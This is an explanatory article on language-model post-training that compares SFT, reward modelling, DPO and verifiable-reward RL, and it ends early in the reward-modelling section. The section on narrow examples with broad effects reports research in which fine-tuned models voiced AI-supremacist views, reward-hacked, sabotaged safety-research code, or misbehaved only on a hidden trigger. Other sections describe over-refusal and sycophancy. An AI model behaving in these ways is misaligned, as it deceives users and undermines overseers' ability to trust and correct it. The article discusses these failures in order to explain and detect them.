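# Why supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and direct preference optimisation fail in different ways

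## What post-training does and how the methods work

Post-training is the further training that turns a language model from a predictor of text into an assistant that answers requests. It starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. The network reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplied along a text, these give the probability of the whole:

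$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them to make a very large collection of text as probable as possible. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this objective puts statistical probability above factual correctness or safety. The objective also contains no term for what the user wanted.

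*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints two outputs from early work with GPT models. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are reasonable guesses at how a document containing those words might continue, but neither follows the instruction.

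A base model often already has the knowledge it needs and lacks only the right behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then adds text about a senator, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

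A base model also reproduces what people write in roughly the proportions in which they write it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a misconception that half of people hold. A useful model should have some representation of the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers. Much of post-training involves selecting in this way among things the base model could already have written.

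### The usual order of stages

Post-training usually runs in three stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) that the previous stage produced. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and trains the model on example responses until it gives them high probability. Preference training comes next and uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that scores any response, and then trains the assistant to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

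Many recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer, for instance to a maths problem, and the model earns a reward only if the answer passes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name, as the last step after SFT and DPO.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the same order. It is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and the checkpoint for every stage. The SFT stage for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, uses about 2.15 million prompts. Some 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 228,000 teach tool use, and roughly 110,000 concern safety. Other language models wrote many of the responses, and the team replaced completions from older models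 such as GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Much of this stage therefore trains the model to imitate another company's assistant.

The DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, by the count in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen response and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses, and the team that built the dataset presumed that the large model's was better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. To make the two responses in a pair differ clearly, the team always included weak models in the pool and used the worst response as the rejected one. In the chat and multi-turn portions, it also limited the difference in length within a pair to 100 tokens.

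The last stage is reinforcement learning on maths, code and general chat. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), it uses a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to one prompt against each other. The name RLVR is slightly imprecise for this stage, because Ettinger and colleagues adapted it from a prompt pool that they describe as covering both verifiable and non-verifiable domains.

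Post-training is short compared with the training that precedes it. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on the team's cluster for Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, while post-training took about nine.

The order of the stages is a convention, and many models depart from it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Instruct went through SFT twice, because its SFT stage starts from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, an open model trained with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Some models skip the initial SFT. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and Olmo 3 has a comparable "RL-Zero" branch. Attributing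 a fault to a stage therefore requires knowing which stages the model went through.

### What each method optimises

We write x for a prompt, y for a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y after x. A model used this way is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here, each action is the choice of the next token.

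SFT minimises the cross-entropy on example responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, here over the dataset 𝒟, and y with the subscript "<t" means the tokens before position t. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave it, so a token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 1% adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss on different text. The log-probabilities of the tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole response, so the only way to lower the loss is to make that exact wording more probable, and making an equally good paraphrase more probable does not help. Training raises the probability of an example with a mistake in the same way as one without, because the loss contains no information about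 which examples are better.

A reward model learns from preference pairs. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores. With y_w for the chosen response (the winner), y_l for the rejected one and r_φ for the score that the reward model assigns, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

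The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. In practice, the reward model is a language model in which developers have replaced the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, which is why Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores cannot show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Giving each response a single score also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja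 and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do contain such cycles.

The second half of RLHF trains the policy against these scores. Its objective is the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

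The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. To estimate the divergence, we sample responses from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β lets the policy move further. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training, where high scores no longer indicate quality (over-optimisation).

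This objective has an exact solution, and most of what distinguishes RLHF and DPO from SFT is easier to see from the solution than from the training procedure:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and one has a reward one point higher, that response becomes 2.7 times as probable as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, a response that started out a thousand times less probable than its rival would still become 22 times more probable if its reward were one point higher, even if the reward model had given it that point by mistake.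 A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. RLHF instead approaches the solution by trial. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards those that scored well. This does not guarantee that a given run will come close to the formula's solution.

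DPO aims at the same solution without the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward through the policy and insert the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

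Δ_θ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, so a positive value means the response has become more probable. The loss falls as Δ_θ for the chosen response increases relative to Δ_θ for the rejected one. β now scales the difference between the two, and Jurafsky and Martin give its typical range as 0.01 to 0.1.

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the RLHF objective can stay the same. Some recipes also drop the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no KL term, so no explicit term keeps the policy near its starting point.

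### Three questions that sort the methods

Three properties of a method account for most of the differences that matter when something goes wrong: what data it learns from, whether its loss fixes the probability of a response or only a difference between two responses, and whether the model learns from its own samples.

| Method | Learns from | What the loss fixes | Own samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
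| SFT | Demonstrations | The probability of the example response | Rarely |
| Reward model | Comparisons | The gap between two scores | Writes no responses |
| RL against a reward model | Scores, and through them comparisons | The average score, less the KL penalty | Yes |
| DPO | Comparisons | The gap between two changes in log-probability | Not in its standard form |
| RLVR | Checked answers | The total probability of accepted answers | Yes |

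The kind of training data limits what a model can be taught. A demonstration requires a person or model that can produce a good answer. A comparison requires only an opinion about two finished answers, and as Jurafsky and Martin remark, people hold opinions about many things they could not make themselves. Comparisons therefore widen the range of what a model can learn, but the model can also pick up the judge's habits, including those unrelated to quality. Training on checked answers avoids this dependence on the judge's taste, but it is possible only for tasks whose answers can be checked.

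The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss is therefore the same whether training doubles the chosen response's probability and leaves the rejected one's alone, or halves the chosen response's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a quarter. In the second case, the preferred response has become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other text that the pair gives no information about. This is called likelihood displacement. It has no counterpart in SFT, whose loss rises whenever the example becomes less probable. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL term, RLVR leaves the variety of solutions unconstrained, because the average reward is the total probability of accepted answers, whether that probability is spread over a thousand solutions or concentrated on one.

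On-policy methods train on responses generated by the current policy, while off-policy methods use responses from elsewhere. In SFT, the policy learns to predict each token from the preceding tokens of an error-free response that someone else wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any errors. Reinforcement learning addresses those errors directly, because the policy generates them during training and they receive low scores.

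DPO does not fit neatly into either on-policy or off-policy training. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses come from the reference model, which is identical to the policy at the start. The pairs then stay fixed as the policy changes, so they become less on-policy. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues compared outputs from their own SFT checkpoint with those of other models, which makes their data partly on-policy. In the heuristic pairs of Olmo 3, both responses come from Qwen models, so neither comes from the policy.

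Other methods combine the same ingredients differently. *KTO* (2024) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Its loss, which *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in full, compares each response's change in log-probability with a baseline instead of a paired response. ORPO adds a comparison between chosen and rejected responses to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen one, so it trains on both the chosen response's probability and the difference between the two, using fixed data and no reference model. SimPO also needs no reference model. It compares log-probabilities per token, which reduces the effect of length, and uses a minimum margin between chosen and rejected responses. Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model learned from comparisons, without changing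 any weights. AI-generated feedback replaces the human judge with a language model and leaves the loss unchanged, so it can supply the comparisons for any of the preference methods.

### Four failures and what they look like

The problems people most often blame on post-training as a whole are over-refusal, excess length, sycophancy and poor calibration. Each needs a definition narrow enough to test.

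Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a user asks, "How do I kill a frozen process on Linux?" and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing," because the question contains the word "kill". Refusing a dangerous request is not over-refusal, so a model's refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked it.

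Length bias is a preference for longer responses that their quality does not justify. The bias may be in a human judge, a reward model or a set of preference pairs, and it produces a long-winded assistant. Asked "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?", such an assistant might reply, "Great question! Boiling is a fascinating process that depends on several factors. At sea level, water boils at 100 °C. In summary, the answer is 100 °C." A long answer is fine when the question needs one. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the bias enters preference data unintentionally because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer responses, and because large models, which supply the chosen responses in heuristic pairs, write more than small ones.

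A sycophantic model endorses what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. If a user writes, "I'm pretty sure you can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Right?" and the model answers, "Yes, you're absolutely right, it's clearly visible from there," the reply is an error but not necessarily sycophancy, because the model might give everyone the same wrong answer. To establish sycophancy, a second test must show that the model answers correctly when the same question comes without the user's opinion.

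Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be a number that the model writes in its answer or the probability that it gives to the answer's tokens, and the two need not match. To the question "What is the capital of Australia, and how sure are you?" a badly calibrated model might answer, "Sydney. I'm 95% sure." Here too a single exchange can only illustrate the problem, because a well-calibrated model is also wrong in one out of twenty answers that it gives with 95% confidence. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts many answers into groups b by confidence and averages the gaps:

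$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in a group and N the number overall. If a model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, that group has a gap of 0.2. Zero is perfect, though only in this one respect: a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

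## Fine-tuning on demonstrations: choosing the examples and spotting what imitation gets wrong

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a set of responses. People can write them, a stronger model can generate them, or the model being trained can generate several candidates, from which a checker keeps the good ones. The choice of source affects how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with responses from the much smaller models being trained. Both sets included only responses that a program had marked correct.

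The developer then joins each prompt to its response and masks the prompt, so its tokens serve as context but add nothing to the loss. Without the mask, the model would also learn to write users' questions, which is sometimes worth allowing. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that including the prompt in the loss helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. Models trained this way fitted their training responses less closely but predicted responses from a different dataset better, which suggests less overfitting.

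The next choices are the learning rate and the number of passes over the data (epochs). Chen and colleagues used two epochs. A learning rate of 0.0001 usually gave good results on the new task but caused severe forgetting. A rate ten times smaller caused less forgetting but never reached the same performance, even after ten epochs.

Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. This guards against memorising particular responses, but it cannot reveal a fault that all the examples share. If every demonstration opens with a compliment, the held-out ones do too, and learning to flatter lowers the held-out loss.

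### Why imitation copies everything

For each prompt, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)+H(p_{\text{data}})$$

The entropy H depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is zero when the model exactly matches the distribution of the examples. If 30% of the demonstrations end with an unnecessary summary, the model with the lowest possible loss ends 30% of its responses that way. The formula does not distinguish between the habits the developer wanted and others that happen to be in the examples.

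Because the loss cannot mark a response as bad, it also does not distinguish good alternatives from bad ones. Suppose the demonstration has the word "car", and the model gives "car" a probability of 0.6, "automobile" 0.3 and "boat" 0.1. The gradient raises the score of "car" and lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, so it lowers the score of "automobile", an acceptable synonym, three times as much as that of "boat", a mistake.

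### Answers beyond the model's knowledge

Demonstrations often contain facts that the base model never learned. Researchers had long suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to make things up, because it has to produce answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

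They first had to establish what the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as "highly known" if the most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned on datasets of equal size with different mixtures of these categories. Some runs stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after five to ten epochs, and others continued for 50, by which time the model had fitted every example. The results for datasets drawn from a single category were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

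| Fine-tuning examples | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Long training on unknown facts cost the model over 40 percentage points on questions it had previously answered reliably. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had fitted few of them, and in the mixed datasets their presence made almost no difference. Across all the mixtures, a simple regression predicted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

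$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

N is the number of examples of each type that the model has fitted so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. Fitting an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy about as much as fitting a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

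Later work confirms the effect but casts doubt on that explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable.

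They then taught the model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, and the random identifiers lowered it by at most four. Names with an intermediate similarity to real ones caused a drop between the two. If the model were merely learning to answer without grounds, both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

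Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that pairs each subject with an answer. Each subject has an internal representation, or key, k, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. To a first approximation, learning a new fact j changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, a_j the new answer and ū_j the average output direction that the model predicted before the update. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier pushes just as hard but overlaps with almost nothing.

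The experiment is persuasive about the invented places, but those examples all involved the relation between a location and its country. Overlap between subjects is a weaker explanation for the earlier finding that damage spread to unrelated types of question, so a learned habit of answering may still be part of the cause.

A developer can detect this failure by collecting a few hundred questions that the base model answers reliably, keeping them out of the training data and asking them again at every checkpoint. If accuracy on these questions falls while the model continues to fit its training examples, the developer is seeing the pattern that both groups observed.

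### Small errors that compound

SFT trains the model only to continue someone else's error-free text, so one mistake while generating its own text can put it in a situation that no demonstration covered.

Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong as long as all the earlier tokens are right, and that every token after its first error is also wrong. A 100-token response then contains about five wrong tokens on average, and a 1,000-token response about 368. If the model recovered immediately from each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes.

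In a classic experiment, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing video game by imitating a human player. Training on more human driving did not stop the kart from leaving the track, because the human seldom got into the positions from which the program had to recover. The researchers then let the program drive, asked the human for the right steering in the positions it reached, and added those answers to the training data. After 15 rounds of this, the kart stayed on the track. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites this work as a seminal demonstration that training on a learner's own behaviour can work better than imitation, even when the same expert supplies the answers.

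Unlike the kart, a language model can write that its last step was wrong and redo it. It is unlikely to learn this from demonstrations that never contain a mistake, which is a reason to leave some corrected errors in the examples.

When errors compound, quality drops as responses get longer, even though the later steps are no harder. One way to confirm this is to have the model continue from the first half of a correct solution and, separately, from the first half of its own attempt. If the continuation of the correct solution is much better, the model can do the later steps but cannot continue well from its own earlier ones.

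### Forgetting earlier skills

Fine-tuning on one task can damage unrelated abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this for SFT and for reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Either method can improve more on the new task by losing more of the old skills, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, performance on older benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only by losing old abilities, and in maths even small gains came with a sharp drop in those abilities.

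They then looked for a quantity that would predict the forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

A quadratic function of this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

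The image experiment also shows that forgetting depended more on the choice of labels than on the loss. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many labellings were equally right. SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning when the correct labels were arbitrary, but less when they were the ones closest to what the starting model already predicted.

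Reinforcement learning finds nearby solutions because it works with the model's own samples. Suppose a model produces four correct wordings of an answer with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and is wrong the remaining 20% of the time. Keeping only the correct samples gives 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, in the same proportions as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution that is always correct is closer to the original, measured by the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old. Here that divergence is 0.22. An SFT dataset containing only the fourth wording would train the model towards a distribution with a divergence of 2.3. Forgetting was best predicted by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from old to new, although both directions predicted it well in the image experiment.

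Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in using negative examples, because it can make the wrong answers it samples less likely. To separate the effect of negative examples from that of training on the model's own samples, Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the chemistry questions. Training on the model's own correct samples, without negative examples, preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, which here contrasted correct and incorrect responses from outside the model, forgot about as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most of their settings, removing the KL penalty made little difference.

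Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting, even if it causes less than SFT. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical images, navigation and financial charts, and found catastrophic forgetting under both methods. They argue that earlier comparisons used too narrow a range of tasks or old datasets that may already have been in the models' pretraining data. They also dispute the KL measurement, arguing that forgetting of an old skill depends on how much the model has changed on prompts that call for that skill. Change on new-task prompts is a guide to this only when the two kinds of prompt are similar. In their experiments, a standard KL penalty on the new task did not prevent forgetting, and it slowed new learning.

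Developers can therefore use the KL divergence on new prompts as an early warning that takes little compute, but a low value does not prove that the model has kept its old skills. The direct test is to run a fixed set of benchmarks unrelated to the new task at every checkpoint. Chen and colleagues included safety tests in theirs, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour too.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

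SFT can make a model forget abilities, but it can also add behaviour that no example contained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

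In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Insecure code was not enough by itself, so the model apparently learned to act like the kind of assistant that would give users insecure code without telling them. The SFT loss cannot prevent this, because a change that makes the model malicious in general may raise the probability of the examples just as well as a change confined to code.

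Reinforcement learning can produce the same result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found broad misalignment in reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers in narrow domains. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely removed the wider effect, much as the security class did in the SFT experiment. This failure therefore comes from the behaviour that training reinforces, whichever training method is used.

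Tests within the training domain will miss misalignment that fine-tuning causes elsewhere. A developer needs to ask open-ended questions on unrelated subjects and sample many answers to each, since most answers from an affected model still look normal. Even that may not be enough, because Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

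### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules change after training. In one task, a card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as ten during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, whereas SFT made it worse. A navigation task with changed directions gave the same pattern. Chu and colleagues still found SFT useful as a first stage, because it taught the model an output format that reinforcement learning could build on.

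The result is real, but the slogan overstates it. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to the card game and attributed much of the failure to training on one fixed set of instructions. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat their reinforcement learning baselines. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar for forgetting: SFT on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning produced the same balance of new and old skills as that model. Since the same loss gives such different results with different responses, these findings suggest that the failures come mostly from the responses.

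Emergent misalignment also counts against the slogan, since there SFT generalises from insecure code to opinions about humanity. Nor does SFT reliably "memorise" its examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned training examples from ten datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested the fine-tuned models on them. For an average of 15.3% of the examples they had just trained on, the models chose the right option in less than a fifth of attempts. Answering a multiple-choice question is a different task from writing the response, so some of these failures may come from the test format.

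Xue and colleagues trace the unlearned examples to five causes: the base model lacks knowledge the example presupposes, it holds a confident belief that contradicts the example, the examples contradict one another, later data overwrites earlier data, or training stops before the model absorbs rare patterns. They tested each diagnosis by applying a matching remedy. For missing knowledge, they trained the base model further on relevant documents and then repeated SFT, which raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial benchmarks by 9.4 to 14.1 points, while extra epochs of SFT alone helped little. The remedies for the other causes gained roughly one to three points each. These gains show that the remedies help but don't confirm the diagnoses, because extra documents might raise a medical score even if particular examples failed for some reason other than missing knowledge.

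### Choices that reduce the damage

The most general precaution is to train on answers the model generated itself. These stay close to what it would already write and seldom contain facts it lacks. In a comparison on Qwen3-4B, discussed under calibration, they also preserved maths accuracy. But as training changes the model, the answers become less representative of its current output. When Chen and colleagues generated all the answers from the starting model, SFT still forgot more than reinforcement learning for a similar gain on the new task. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially and took less compute than sampling at every step.

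The training target matters even when the model writes every response itself. In on-policy self-distillation, a teacher version of the model supplies target probabilities for each token of the model's own samples. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares the result with the least disruptive policy that has the same success rate. The additional KL divergence is

$$z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{+}\,\|\,B^{+}\big)+(1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{-}\,\|\,B^{-}\big)$$

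Here z is the starting model's success rate, p⁺ and p⁻ are its distributions over correct and incorrect answers, and B⁺ and B⁻ are the corresponding distributions under the teacher's guidance. Every change in how the model words its answers adds to the divergence, even if the model gets no more of them right. Inferring extra forgetting from this extra divergence assumes the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues observed, which Luo and colleagues dispute.

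Filtering examples by whether the model already answers them correctly addresses invention more directly. The results in the table above suggest removing unknown facts and keeping those the model gets right only some of the time, because training on the most familiar facts alone gave lower overall accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also tried changing the answers to unknown questions to "I don't know". When half the examples in the dataset were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and long training no longer reduced it. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so accuracy across all questions fell from 43% to about 36%. Filtering also requires a lot of computation (170 model runs per example in this study) and is harder for long responses, where one paragraph may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts.

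Fewer passes help, as early stopping did, because the model learns familiar material first. However, it then learns rare and difficult examples less well, and Xue and colleagues gained nearly two points by adding epochs until validation performance stopped improving. It therefore makes sense to use held-out results to choose the number of passes, provided that the held-out set includes old facts and skills as well as new examples.

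When earlier data is mixed into training, the loss still covers the old behaviour. Xue and colleagues shuffled all their datasets together and gave extra weight to any on which the model's accuracy had dropped. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, but on the first tenth of the summarisation data, where overwriting was worst, a score for overlap with the reference summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.53.

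The earlier data is often unavailable, as it is for most base models. Kaplan and colleagues instead trained for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy of the model, and penalised divergence from that copy's output probabilities during the rest of SFT. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes in the weights worked much less well in their tests. However, Luo and colleagues report less forgetting in reinforcement learning when they limit changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks.

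If the model does not need new facts, Kaplan and colleagues offer the simpler option of updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In the controlled experiment, a model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. On Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, factual accuracy fell 0.9 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 under standard SFT. The resulting assistant was somewhat weaker. An automatic judge preferred it to a baseline 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT and 38.8% for the base model.

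## Fitting a reward model and training against it

Unlike SFT, RLHF trains the policy on scores from a reward model, which is fitted to people's comparisons of answers. When those scores are wrong, the policy can earn more reward without giving better answers. Many failures of RLHF therefore begin in the reward model but become visible only in the policy's answers.

### Collecting the comparisons

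Reward modelling normally starts with the SFT checkpoint, which writes two or more responses to each prompt. Raters then choose the one they prefer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used about 64,000 such choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Contractors made these choices by following a list of quality criteria.

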